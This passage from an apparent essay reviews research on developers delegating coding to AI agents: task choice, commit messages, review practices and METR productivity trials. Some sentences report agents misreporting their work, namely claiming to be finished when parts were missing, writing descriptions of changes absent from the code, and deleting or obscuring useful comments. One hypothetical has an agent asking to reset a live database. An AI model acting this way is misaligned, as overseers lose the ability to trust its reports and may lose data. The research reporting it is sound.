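| Following a well-defined plan | 28 | 2 |
| Tedious or repetitive work | 26 | 0 |
| Boilerplate (standard code that many programs need) | 25 | 0 |
| Documentation | 20 | 0 |
| Writing tests | 19 | 2 |
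| General debugging | 12 | 8 |
| High-level plans and architecture | 13 | 23 |
| Complex tasks | 3 | 16 |
| Fitting into existing or old code | 3 | 17 |
| Business logic and specialist knowledge | 2 | 15 |
| Code that needs no checking or changes | 5 | 23 |
| Replacing human expertise or decisions | 0 | 12 |

These figures count the people who mentioned a task, so 33 to 1 isn't a success rate. Even so, agents clearly suited work that a developer could describe completely, and did badly when the necessary knowledge was unwritten or scattered through old code. The date filter involves both kinds of work. Adding two boxes to a page is routine, but the company's rule of counting days by head-office time isn't available to an agent unless someone has written it down.

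Opinions on planning were the most divided, probably because planning covers different tasks. Eleven respondents found agents suitable for brainstorming and five did not, and some asked an agent to challenge their own proposals. Far fewer trusted one to choose the software's architecture (its overall structure). One respondent would never use a model for system design. Another valued it for catching blind spots but wouldn't let it plan alone.

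The developers Huang and colleagues observed kept control of the plan. Of the 11 who were building something new, eight wrote the plan themselves, two revised the agent's draft and one had the agent polish a plan he had written. Two plans had about 70 steps, but neither developer let the agent carry out more than six at once. Across all 13 developers, the median was about two steps per prompt.

How closely the developers supervised the agent depended on how well they knew the work. The nine who delegated tasks within their own expertise reviewed every change. Three who worked outside theirs watched the agent's decisions and tested the results, but didn't necessarily read the code. The last participant wrote the code himself and used the agent for explanations. The three working outside their expertise fit a little awkwardly with the paper's title, since "vibing" means trusting generated code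 without reading it carefully. They still controlled the agent, for example by refusing software packages it tried to install, but they read the code less closely where they were least able to spot a mistake by eye.

The stakes also affect how much people delegate at once. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) found in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* that developers of production business software usually gave agents small tasks that took up to a minute or so. For a prototype, one participant let an agent run for 20 to 25 minutes.

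### Do developers simply keep what models do badly?

The three Microsoft papers explain the limits on what developers hand over largely by what the work means to people, but much of the evidence fits a simpler explanation, that developers keep the tasks models do badly. In most of the tasks that Huang and colleagues' table lists as unsuitable, agents got stuck, missed the context or rewrote things that already existed. Developers at Microsoft complained about invented facts and code that nobody could maintain. *AI Where It Matters* itself attributes the low interest in AI for system design to gaps in what the tools could do.

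Identity and accountability also don't explain the differences between tasks well. In the same survey, 97% of developers identified with coding and 95% felt accountable for it, the highest figures for any of the 20 tasks. Yet the median answer for development was to let AI produce the work, subject to approval. Only 35% identified with stakeholder communication and 62% felt accountable for it, both second from last, but developers restricted AI much more there. The odds ratios of 0.78 and 0.82 don't contradict this, because the model had already adjusted for the kind of work. They describe differences within each kind, so they don't explain why developers let AI do less in mentoring than in testing.

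Developers' sense of identity also doesn't easily explain why some set up new projects themselves. At Microsoft, only 42% identified with setting up and maintaining their working environment. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 116 developers in Bangladesh and watched 14 build a small web application. Set-up was the task these 14 most often kept for themselves, and their reason was practical. One participant chose the packages himself because Claude "sometimes installs a version that doesn't even exist". Several also kept authentication (the code that checks who a user is) and database design, because mistakes there have serious consequences.

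Latif and colleagues interpret this as a judgement about the effort of checking. A developer can prevent a bad package choice in a few minutes but may need much longer to trace the damage later. This explains more than the model's ability alone, because a model could be right most of the time and still not be worth the risk. Participants also made small fixes by hand when instructing the agent would have taken as long and cost money. Even so, no two of the 14 participants divided the work the same way, and Huang and colleagues' respondents considered agents suitable for starting new projects by 10 to 4.

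The Microsoft data can't properly separate these explanations, because the statistical model didn't include how well each developer thought AI did each task. Someone who identifies strongly with coding is probably good at it and may notice more of the AI's mistakes. That alone could produce the odds ratio of 0.78. Accountability is also hard to separate from doubts about quality, since answering for an AI's work is only uncomfortable if the work might be wrong.

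Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026) provide better evidence that ability isn't the only factor in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*. In August and September 2026, more than a year after the Microsoft survey, they asked who should do each of 19 tasks, with options ranging from the human alone to the agent alone. The table shows some of the answers from 171 people who used agents and, for comparison, the share of 69 non-users who chose the human.

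| Task | Users: human | Users: both equally | Users: agent | Non-users: human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding what counts as acceptable use of AI | 90% | 8% | 2% | 97% |
| Final judgement that a change is ready to ship | 86% | 8% | 6% | 96% |
| Deciding what a task must achieve | 83% | 9% | 8% | 95% |
| Reviewing a change for gaps and risks | 36% | 28% | 36% | 51% |
| Writing code and checking it with tests | 15% | 19% | 66% | 59% |
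| Mechanical restructuring and fixes | 8% | 14% | 78% | 46% |
| Throwaway prototypes | 4% | 12% | 84% | 41% |

Agent users were evenly split on who should review a change for problems, so many of them evidently think an agent can do it well. But 86% still wanted a human to decide whether the change is ready. This gap suggests that developers don't keep only the tasks that models do badly. Nearly everyone also agreed that developers must answer for an agent's mistakes, which gives them a reason to make the final decision themselves, even when an agent finds the problems.

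This survey also has limits. Ververs and colleagues recruited through LinkedIn and their own contacts, and 63% of those who named a country worked in Germany. They also asked who *should* do each task, which encourages answers that sound responsible. But the order of the tasks was nearly the same among users and non-users, even though non-users wanted far more human involvement in general. Developers seem to agree fairly well on which tasks to hand over first, but much less on how many to hand over.

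How well models perform probably determines much of which technical work developers hand over, and responsibility determines who approves it. Some developers also keep work because they enjoy it. One Microsoft developer didn't want AI to write all the code "because I enjoy coding", and a better model wouldn't change that. Other reasons are mixed. Developers defended mentoring as a human relationship, but one also worried about quality, objecting that "the cost of it getting it wrong is terrible". Everyone in the survey could explain why they wanted to keep a task, so counting those reasons would be the most direct test of the two explanations. *AI Where It Matters* quotes many of them but gives no counts.

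## Why do some developers still write comments and descriptions by hand?

Documentation was among the tasks developers handed over most readily. Yet Goedecke, who asks an agent to attempt every code change, almost always writes the pull request description himself. He also writes his own issues, Slack messages and architecture decision records (short documents that explain a design choice). Whether a developer delegates a piece of writing seems to depend on what it is for and who will read it.

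### What each text is for

A programmer can usually work out what code does by reading it, so people use comments and descriptions to record what the code can't show.

| Text | Main reader | What it might contain for the date filter |
|---|---|---|
| Comment | Whoever next edits those lines | Why days follow head-office time |
| Commit message | Someone tracing when and why a line changed | What this step changed, and the problem it solved |
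| Pull request description | The reviewer | What the manager asked for, and what needs a close look |
| Design record | Someone who later questions the decision | The time zones considered, and why the team chose one |
| Issue or chat message | Colleagues | A question to the finance team about its daily totals |

*What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) lists five roles of a pull request, two of which are recording why a change was made and recording who proposed and approved it.

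Comments are the easiest place to see the difference between restating code and explaining it. Here are three lines from the date filter, under two comments (the lines that start with #, which the computer ignores):

```python
# Return the sales from midnight on the first day to midnight after the last.
# Use head-office time even for sales abroad: finance checks this list against its daily totals.
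start = midnight(first_day, HEAD_OFFICE)
end = midnight(last_day + ONE_DAY, HEAD_OFFICE)
return [sale for sale in sales if start <= sale.time < end]
```

Anyone who can read the three lines could write the first comment, including a model that knows nothing about the company. The second depends on an arrangement with the finance team that appears nowhere in the code. Without that comment, a developer or an agent might notice that a sale in Tokyo shows up under the wrong local date and try to correct it by changing the filter to use the customer's time. The page would look right, but finance's totals would stop matching.

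Developers often left the reason for a change out of the commit message long before agents wrote code. Sun, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts*, traced the reasons behind 63 commits made in 2021 or earlier to five Java projects. Commit messages mostly gave the goal of a change, while the need for it and the rejected alternatives were more often in issues and pull requests. For example, a developer of the networking library OkHttp wrote in a commit message that the project was dropping support for a protocol extension called ALPN. The reason, a bug that could crash Android apps, was in a code comment and two issues.

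### Reasons the model doesn't have

A model can only pass on a reason that it has access to. If the finance team's request is in an issue, an agent may find it. Sun and colleagues built a tool that uses a language model to search a change's linked documents. It found 93% of the sentences that gave a goal, need or alternative, but nearly half of what it picked out gave none of these.

A search can't find reasons that nobody wrote down. In *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, Lumbroso (2026) describes returning to a neglected tool that frees disk space on GitHub's build machines. Too much of the reasoning behind it "lived only in my head", so Lumbroso often had to reconstruct old decisions to review a pull request. Lumbroso wrote those decisions down and now asks every contributor to explain the reasoning behind a change. Lumbroso recorded, for example, why the tool leaves the swap file (disk space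 used as extra memory) alone by default. Removing it can cause failures that look unrelated, and one user needed a couple of days to trace such a failure.

Reviewers complain that generated descriptions leave out this kind of information. In July 2026, Willison quoted the engineer Kenton Varda, who had just banned AI-written commit messages, pull request descriptions and issues from his team. Varda said they listed details he could easily see in the code but omitted "the higher-level framing" he needed to understand it. Kim learned about trade-offs and how to deal with failures from older descriptions, and misses them (*Learning from old school pull requests*, 2026).

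*Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) examined 2,823 commit messages from agents' security work and found that 70.4% both described the change and gave a reason for it. This is some evidence against the complaint that agents only list their edits. Security fixes are probably an easy case, since the reason is usually the weakness being fixed, and a plausible reason may not be the one the developer had in mind. But a developer who explains the purpose in the prompt has already given the model the information it needs to state that purpose.

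In the same study, maintainers accepted 45.6% of the pull requests whose messages gave both and 58.0% of the others. Copilot and Devin wrote 82% of the fuller messages, and maintainers merge their pull requests less often than other agents' anyway, so the gap doesn't mean that reasons put reviewers off.

### Length

Some developers object to the amount of text even when it's accurate. Boykis (2026), in *Write for people*, contrasts "Bumped dependencies", which any programmer understands, with a two-sentence generated version about a "scheduled dependency refresh" that adds almost nothing. Lahtinen (2026), in *Please keep code descriptions simple*, finds long descriptions hard to concentrate on and asks contributors to explain why they changed something and leave the rest to the code.

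At least one popular tool, Claude Code, writes much longer commit messages than people do. In *Agent or Human?*, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) compared agent and human commits within the same repositories and found a median message length of 73 words for Claude Code and 10 for people. Some of the extra length may be justified, because Claude Code's commits also changed more lines (a median of 60 across the whole data set, against 21 for people). Copilot's messages were much closer to human ones, with a median of 14 words across the data set. Human messages have also grown a little, from 7 words in 2020–21 to 9 in 2025–26, but a model may have written some of them, because the study counted every commit without a recognised sign of AI as human.

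A short message written by hand isn't necessarily better than an agent's. In *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, GPT-4o gave agents' commit messages a median score of 4 out of 10 and people's a median of 2. Agents also scored higher when the study compared each message with one that another model had generated from the diff alone. That comparison favours messages that restate the diff, since one that mentioned something outside it, such as finance's daily totals, would match the generated message less closely. People did slightly better than agents at describing whole pull requests, but the agents date from 2024 and 2025.

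Layout may matter as well as length. Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues found in *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (2026) that Codex used headings and lists more than four other agents did, and that its pull requests closed fastest. But half of them closed within about a minute, which is hardly enough time to read a description and a diff.

### Comments that agents add and delete

Coding agents vary widely in how much they comment. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) measured the percentage of added lines that were comments in pull requests up to July 2025. The median was 7.6% for Claude Code, 6.5% for Copilot and 4.2% for Cursor, but zero for Codex, Devin and people. Claude Code's pull requests were also more than nine times as large as people's, and very small changes are more likely to need no comments.

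Instructions can change how much a model comments its code, but some models respond much less than others. *Talking to Itself While Coding* (2026) measured the share of comments in models' code output. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite's share fell from 39.5% by default to 0.1% in the no-comments condition, while Qwen3-235B's fell only from 37.7% to 26.6%. The developer behind Big Machine noticed that Claude Code, once "super verbose", had begun to leave comments out. The developer suspected that a forgotten instruction was the cause and wanted the comments back.

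Developers can delete surplus comments, as Goedecke does, but losing a useful one is worse because the loss is easy to miss in a large diff. Lawson (2025) lists this among agents' typical mistakes in *How I use AI agents to write code*. The agent either deletes a note such as "this is a dumb hack that we plan to remove in version X" or turns it into a "Very Official Sounding Comment" that hides the original meaning. In the date filter, the warning about finance might become "Ensures consistent time handling across reports", which is true but would no longer warn anyone against changing the time zone. The blog Koodihommia (2026) also describes agents deleting comments that explain why the code is the way it is and adding ones that explain the obvious.

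The case for writing comments by hand rests almost entirely on anecdotes like these. Neither Lawson nor Koodihommia counts how often agents remove useful comments. Kraishan counts the comments agents add but doesn't judge whether they are useful. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) also finds more comments in AI-generated files than in human ones, but that doesn't show how often agents delete useful ones.

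Writing by hand is much better documented for descriptions than for comments. None of these developers describes writing all their comments by hand. Lawson starts a fresh session and has an agent look for mistakes in the diff. Koodihommia added a standing instruction that agents must explain any workaround in a comment. Lahtinen asks people who use language models to write their own comments, but would prefer that they not use the tools at all. Goedecke accepts code from agents and insists on his own words only in descriptions and messages.

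### A sign that someone has read the change

Goedecke writes descriptions himself partly because he finds that models write too much and express the core idea of a change badly. Even if they wrote well, he would still do it to signal to reviewers that he has reviewed the change and they won't be the first people to read it. He makes an exception for trivial changes where the agent's description is a single sentence.

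In *I want your own words*, the programmer seanmonstar (2026) shares this worry as a reviewer. When he receives a generated report, he can't tell whether the sender understood it well enough to answer questions. Willison also quotes Tim Schilling, who, writing about contributing to the web framework Django, says it is "demoralizing to communicate with a facade of a human".

However, the signal is easy to fake, because a developer can describe what they asked for without opening the diff, and an agent can write briefly if told to. Horikawa and colleagues removed the explicit signs of AI from commits and tried to identify the agents' work from what remained. When their best detector for the full data set flagged a commit as an agent's, it was right only a third of the time. Among commits with similar message lengths and change sizes, their main detector could barely distinguish Claude Code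 from people. A short, plain description from a stranger therefore proves little, though colleagues who know Goedecke can reasonably trust his.

Writing a description by hand may still help the author. LLVM, a large compiler project, strongly recommends that contributors write their own descriptions "to ensure sufficient self review and understanding of the work". Lahtinen agrees that writing them helps people understand their changes. This is plausible, since it's hard to explain a change without thinking about it, but neither source offers measurements.

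An unchecked description can also be false. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, found a serious mismatch between description and code in 1.7% of 23,247 agent pull requests. They classified 432 partial or serious mismatches by hand and found that the most common fault (45.4%) was claiming a change that the code didn't contain. Maintainers accepted 28.3% of the seriously mismatched requests, compared with 80.0% of the rest.

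The 1.7% is a rough figure. The automatic score used to calculate it missed nearly half of the mismatches people had found in a test sample, and about a quarter of the cases it flagged were false alarms. Some mismatches were probably abandoned work, since Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to look for empty diffs and phrases like "I'm starting to work on it". They had no human pull requests for comparison, so the study isn't evidence that people describe their changes more accurately.

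### What projects require

Some open-source projects have turned these preferences into rules. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, classified 281 policies on AI contributions. Of these, 83.3% permitted or encouraged AI for code, but for communication only 13.9% permitted it and 27.8% prohibited it. The monitoring project Vector encourages contributors to use AI but tells them to "keep conversations human". The database project DuckDB may hide comments it believes a model wrote.

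Hora and colleagues use "communication" to mean comments, discussions and review feedback, and they count pull requests, commits and documentation as code contributions. Their findings therefore don't show that more than a quarter of these projects require handwritten descriptions. More than half of the policies don't mention communication at all.

Rules about descriptions and commit messages differ from project to project.

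| Project | Rule |
|---|---|
| LLVM | Strongly recommends that contributors write descriptions themselves; tools may translate or copy-edit |
| web-platform-tests | One person must write the description; any generated text must be labelled and set apart |
| Linebender | Bans generated descriptions, except translations that the contributor discloses |
| DebOps | A model may write the whole commit message if a person reviews it |

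Linebender argues that nobody should ask others to read text that takes longer to read than it took to create. This matters most in open source, where a few maintainers receive work from strangers. DebOps focuses more on the result, and requires commit messages to explain what changed and why, without filler, whether a person or a model wrote them.

### Writing that developers are glad to delegate

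Most developers decide separately which kinds of writing to keep and which to give to a model. Microsoft's developers accepted AI-written documentation as long as they could approve it (level 3). LLVM is cautious about descriptions but allows generated documentation that a contributor has checked and edited. When a model documents how to call a function, most of the information it needs is already in the code.

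Some developers also delegate commit messages. The programmer Sanglard gives his agent seven rules for writing them and forbids it to add comments to code it hasn't changed. A commenter on pragdave's *Clean Code is Good For AIs, Too* was surprised to find Claude Code's comments almost always useful, but found its commit messages too detailed. These accounts are anecdotes, like Lawson's, and deserve about as much weight.

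Developers have a new reason to care about this text because agents read it too. *Lore* (2026) argues that an agent should be able to learn from the commit history why old code is the way it is before changing it, but that the commit messages agents write usually just summarise the diff. If so, later agents can learn little from a history written by agents. The paper doesn't demonstrate this effect.

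DoltHub (2026), a blog post from a database company, recommends writing fewer comments for agents and using clearer names instead. Comments take up some of the limited text a model can process at once, and an outdated comment can mislead an agent into relying on a check that someone has since removed. A well-named function could replace the first comment in the date filter, but an agent couldn't learn about finance's daily totals from a name.

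## How carefully do developers check the code they delegated?

A handwritten description suggests that the author has read the change, but it doesn't show how closely. In surveys, most developers say they check generated code before they submit it, but only about half say they always do. Many look less closely at what an agent does while it works than at the code it produces. Checking less is sometimes sensible, since a throwaway script needs less checking than a payment system.

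### Reading, running and testing

A developer can check an agent's work in several ways, and each catches different mistakes. Suppose an agent builds a date filter that counts days by the customer's local time instead of head-office time.

| Check | What the developer would see |
|---|---|
| Opening the page and entering two ordinary dates | A list that looks right |
| Running the tests the agent wrote | No failures |
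| Reading the diff | The wrong time zone, if the developer knows the rule and looks for it |
| Testing a foreign sale made close to midnight | The sale listed under the wrong day |

Some developers take passing tests as evidence that code is correct, according to interviews in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* cited by *From Delegation to Action Approval*. But an agent's tests can pass on incorrect code when the tests and the code share the same wrong assumption. An agent's own report is no substitute for a check either. In the survey of 203 coding agent users that Wu, Wermke and colleagues ran for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 41% said an agent had often claimed to be finished when parts were missing or broken.

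To review generated code, 63% of these users compared it with the requirements, 56% inspected the diff and 53% focused on understanding the approach. Fewer relied on automated tests (38%) or another AI tool (12%).

Developers also check at different times. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 69.2% of software practitioners interrupted, redirected or stopped agents when necessary, and 30.8% reviewed changes step by step. About half (52.3%) checked the result once the agent had finished, and 40.2% let it run with little active monitoring. These answers overlap because a developer can leave an agent unmonitored while it works and then read every line it wrote.

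No number of checks proves that the filter is right, so the developer has to decide when to stop. It is reasonable to stop when the mistakes another check is likely to catch don't justify the effort of checking. That point depends on how hard the code is to read and how much harm a mistake could do.

### When reading costs more than writing

People who write code know which cases they considered and which solutions they rejected, but a reader has to work these out from the code. Developers who delegate are therefore in much the same position as the Microsoft reviewers in Bacchelli and Bird's study, who often didn't know the code well enough to find its defects. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 59% found it very or extremely demanding to understand and review code they hadn't written, the highest share for any of ten supervision activities. In the same survey, 55% had trouble reviewing large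 changes and 51% had trouble spotting problems in code that looked plausible.

Failed attempts take up time, and how much depends on how quickly the developer recognises them. In an invented example, a change would take 60 minutes by hand, each request to the agent takes 5 minutes and a full check takes 15. If one attempt in three succeeds, the developer needs three attempts on average. Requesting and fully checking all three takes 60 minutes, so delegation saves no time. If the developer can reject each failure in thirty seconds, as Goedecke usually does, and fully checks only the successful attempt, the total falls to 31 minutes with the same acceptance rate.

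To reject generated code quickly, developers need a fairly clear idea of the right solution. They have that idea in code they know well, but they can also write such code quickly themselves. Many compare delegating a task with doing it themselves before they start. Of the agent users, 59% worked without an agent when doing the task themselves was faster or easier, and 38% did so when guiding and correcting the agent would take more effort than the task.

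Reading a model's code is more likely to take less effort than writing it when the developer would otherwise have to learn something first. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) quotes a developer using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically at steps such as a commit) for the first time. He estimated that the work would have taken three more hours without AI. Another participant said of maintaining a very specialised part of the code that "there is no way agent mode can do better than me."

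Delegating unfamiliar work saves less than it seems to, because a developer who has never written a Git hook is also less able to notice a bad one. Running the code can catch some mistakes. The developer can check in a minute whether a script blocks a faulty commit, but that test wouldn't reveal a mistake in how the script handles passwords.

### How many developers always check

The 42% estimate for the AI-written share of code comes from Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026), which is based on 1,149 responses from October 2025. In the same survey, 96% of developers said they don't fully trust AI-generated code to be functionally correct, but only 48% said they always check it before committing. Sonar sells code-checking tools, so it benefits if developers worry about unchecked code.

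Both figures depend on how Sonar grouped the answers. The 96% includes everyone except the 4% who "completely" agreed that they trust the code, so people who somewhat agreed count as not fully trusting it. The 48% are those who completely agreed that they always check. Another 27% somewhat agreed, which presumably means that they usually check, and 14% disagreed. Almost all developers (95%) put at least some effort into reviewing, testing and correcting AI output, and 59% called that effort moderate or substantial, so the 48% figure does not mean that half of developers commit code without looking at it.

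Of the developers surveyed, 38% said AI code took more effort to review than colleagues' code, while 27% said it took less. Among those with ten years' experience or less, 40% found AI code harder to review, compared with 29% of those with twenty years or more. The more experienced group was also less likely to agree that AI code often looks correct but isn't reliable (48% against 66%). Sonar suggests that experienced developers may choose their uses of AI more carefully, or may be confident that they can catch its mistakes. The survey can't show whether that confidence is justified.

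The comparison with colleagues' code also provides little evidence about whether delegation saves time. Generated code could take more effort to review than a colleague's code, which the colleague has usually run and can explain, but reviewing it could still take less effort than writing the code by hand.

Sonar calls the result a "verification bottleneck" and ends its report by recommending its own product, SonarQube. It says developers who didn't use SonarQube were 80% more likely to report that AI had increased outages. The underlying figures are 7% of non-users and 4% of users, and companies that buy such a product may differ from others in many other ways.

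Frequent and infrequent AI users spent nearly the same share of their week, 23–25%, on tedious or frustrating work. The frequent users were more likely to name correcting AI-generated code as a source of that work.

### Agent actions that the diff doesn't show

Before it finishes, an agent may ask permission to run commands, read files or connect to other services. While building the date filter, it might ask to reset the sales database so that its tests start from a clean state. This is harmless on a practice copy, but on the live database it would delete the company's sales records. The diff would look the same in both cases.

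Wu and colleagues asked about the code and these actions separately. They recruited through social media, mainly LinkedIn, and through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys. They received 583 submissions in August and September 2026. They removed 122 for incomplete answers, failed attention checks, duplicates and similar problems. They removed another 251, all from the social-media group, because the respondents finished in under 13 minutes a survey designed to take 20 to 30. After a manual review they removed seven more, including one with an answer that began "A strong survey response would be:", which left 203.

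This heavy screening probably removed some honest people who answer quickly, and it may have missed some bots. The main results pointed the same way in both groups, which is reassuring because the time limit removed nobody from Prolific. But the respondents aren't a sample of professional developers in general. Only 52.7% worked as software developers or engineers, and about a third answered as freelancers or independent developers.

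About half of the respondents (105 of 202) said they carefully reviewed most or all generated code. Of these, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review, compared with 67% of the other respondents. This difference could be due to chance.

The 61% sounds worse than it is, because Wu and colleagues listed seven types of action and counted anyone who often approved even one of them without close review. In the whole sample, the share who often did so for a given type ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Approving an action without close review can be reasonable if the action is familiar and harmless. People who inspected diffs were less likely to do this for four of the riskier types, including destructive commands and changes to live configurations.

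Among respondents who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavier use could have led people both to hear of more problems and to approve more actions. Part of the difference may arise because some people tend to tick more boxes in any survey.

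### Autonomy and the effort of supervision

The same respondents rated how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work). Just over half chose 4 or 5 for testing (53%) and documentation (51%), but only 34% did for planning. Developers' overall tendencies to give higher or lower ratings accounted for 27.6% of the variation in ratings, while differences between the activities' average ratings accounted for 2.1%.

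This agrees with the Microsoft survey, where some developers were consistently more permissive than others, but here people described what they actually did. The activity may still matter to each person. If one developer trusts an agent with tests but not plans, and another does the reverse, the averages for the two activities are equal. The remaining 70.3% of the variation includes such differences, as well as measurement error.

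Most respondents said agents had reduced their workload (83%) and the mental effort of their tasks (72%). Yet 63% rated at least five of the ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding, and half of all respondents reported both this level of demand and a lighter workload. Both can be true because someone can work fewer hours but spend more of those hours concentrating on unfamiliar changes. Wu and colleagues connect this to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that automation can leave people with the hardest part of a job, monitoring a system they no longer operate themselves.

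### How much time checking takes

Researchers first measured how long checking takes with completion tools. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2022), programmers worked with Copilot, then labelled recordings of their sessions with what they were doing at each moment. They spent about a fifth of their time verifying suggestions. Programmers sometimes accept a suggestion first and think about the code later, so the pause before acceptance alone underestimates the time they spend checking. The researchers devised a correction for this.

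The best-known trial of AI coding tools comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Between February and June 2025, Becker and colleagues had 16 experienced developers complete 246 tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. The developers listed real tasks and estimated how long each would take. The researchers then randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

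Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. At those rates, a task that takes an hour by hand would take about 71 minutes with AI, but the developer would believe it took 48.

The developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's generations. Three-quarters said they read every line of AI-generated code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then undid everything and wrote the solution himself. This is the time-consuming kind of failure in the invented example above, and a developer who overestimates how much time AI saves is likely to keep trying to use it for too long.

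In 44 recorded tasks with AI allowed, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. That is roughly 6 of the 71 minutes per task, while using AI made tasks 11 minutes longer. Reviewing and cleaning up therefore can't explain the whole slowdown, even if AI saved the developers no time elsewhere. The 9% also leaves out some of the checking, because the researchers counted testing and debugging separately. The difference from the earlier figure of a fifth may come partly from how each study categorized the work and partly from the tools.

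Becker and colleagues found some evidence that the slowdown came partly from the developers' knowledge of their projects and from the projects' size and complexity. AI slowed developers more on the kinds of task they already knew well. The result applied to experts working in large, mature codebases, and Becker and colleagues warned against extending it to most software work. The models used are also long out of date, so the 19% slowdown is now mainly of historical interest. The gap between measured and perceived time is still a good reason to distrust developers' own estimates of how much time AI saves them.

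### What METR's later studies can establish

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of whom had also taken part in the first. METR (2026) reported that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones. The confidence intervals run from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase for the returning developers and from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase for the new ones, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

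The true saving was probably larger, because the people and tasks that gained most from AI were missing from the study. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, which made it hard to measure how long either task took.

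METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed developers up materially but that this type of trial has become unreliable. Developers' selection of tasks may also have affected the first trial to some extent. One participant writes in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that they held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

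METR has also tried methods that don't require anyone to give up AI. *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (METR, 2026) used a language model to read 5,305 Claude Code sessions from seven METR staff and estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same successful work. The estimates were about 1.5 to 13 times as long as the staff spent.

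METR treats these numbers as a soft upper limit, partly because people use agents for work they would never have done by hand. The method may also miss much of the time developers spend checking the code themselves, because it counts a ten-minute period as work only if the person typed a message to the agent during it. Half an hour spent reading a diff could go uncounted.

METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers, 87 of them software engineers, between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, gave lower estimates of value than any other group. They may have been more realistic, or the earlier result may have influenced them too much.

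The newest of these studies, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), is a pilot from November. Participants had eight hours to speed up a model-training script, and METR randomly gave them either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, both made by Anthropic. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Because everyone gets the same task, participants can't hold back tasks that suit AI best. But both groups used AI, so the result compares the two models and doesn't show how much time either saves over working by hand. The task is also unusually easy to check in one respect, because timing the script shows whether it got faster.

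The follow-ups give good reason not to quote the 19% slowdown as a description of current tools, but they don't provide a reliable replacement figure. None of the published results separates time spent checking from time spent on everything else.

### Choosing what to check

Developers who delegate a lot can't read everything with equal care. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with agent-generated code. Reading selectively is sensible if developers choose what to skip based on how much damage a mistake would do, how soon someone would notice it and how easily the team could undo it.

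By that standard, some parts of the date filter need more checking than others. One look in the browser is enough to check the position of the two boxes. The lines that decide where a day begins need a careful reading and a test with times close to midnight, because finance relies on the totals and a small error might go unnoticed for months. The same lines would hardly matter in a prototype that the team planned to delete on Friday.

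Selective checking becomes neglect when the reason for skipping a check has nothing to do with the change. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* reasonably adjusted their oversight to risk and complexity, but they also adjusted it to time pressure. One described almost abandoning review when a delivery was due, and 42.1% sometimes reduced or skipped their review of the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. After an agent had performed reliably several times, 31.8% paid less attention. That is reasonable if the next task resembles the previous ones, but several good changes to page layouts are poor evidence that an agent will handle time zones correctly.

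Many developers match some of their checks to risk. Half of Wu and colleagues' respondents required additional human review for high-risk changes, and 63% required approval or warnings before risky actions. But respondents who gave agents more autonomy were no more likely to use such safeguards. The 65 who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm approved six of the seven types of action without close review more often than others did. Some of them may work in restricted environments where an agent can do little damage. The survey covered access restrictions in general, but it didn't establish whether they made those approvals safe.

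Half of the respondents also agreed that they sometimes approve code they don't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. That could be fine for a script whose output they can check at a glance, but it's a bad reason to approve code that handles payments. Neither this survey nor Sonar's linked skipped checks to the risk of particular changes, so we can't tell from the share of unchecked code how much of it was left unchecked through neglect.

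Only 21% of Wu and colleagues' respondents said they relied on another developer to review agent-generated code. Those who did might reasonably check less themselves. Many of the freelancers probably had no colleague to ask, so their own check may be the only time a person reads the code.

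## Does slower code review cancel the gain from faster writing?

In most companies, a colleague has to review code after its author has checked it. If agents help authors submit more code than colleagues can read, finished changes wait for review and faster writing may produce little extra software. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in software delivery, though a company that sells AI review sponsored the survey.

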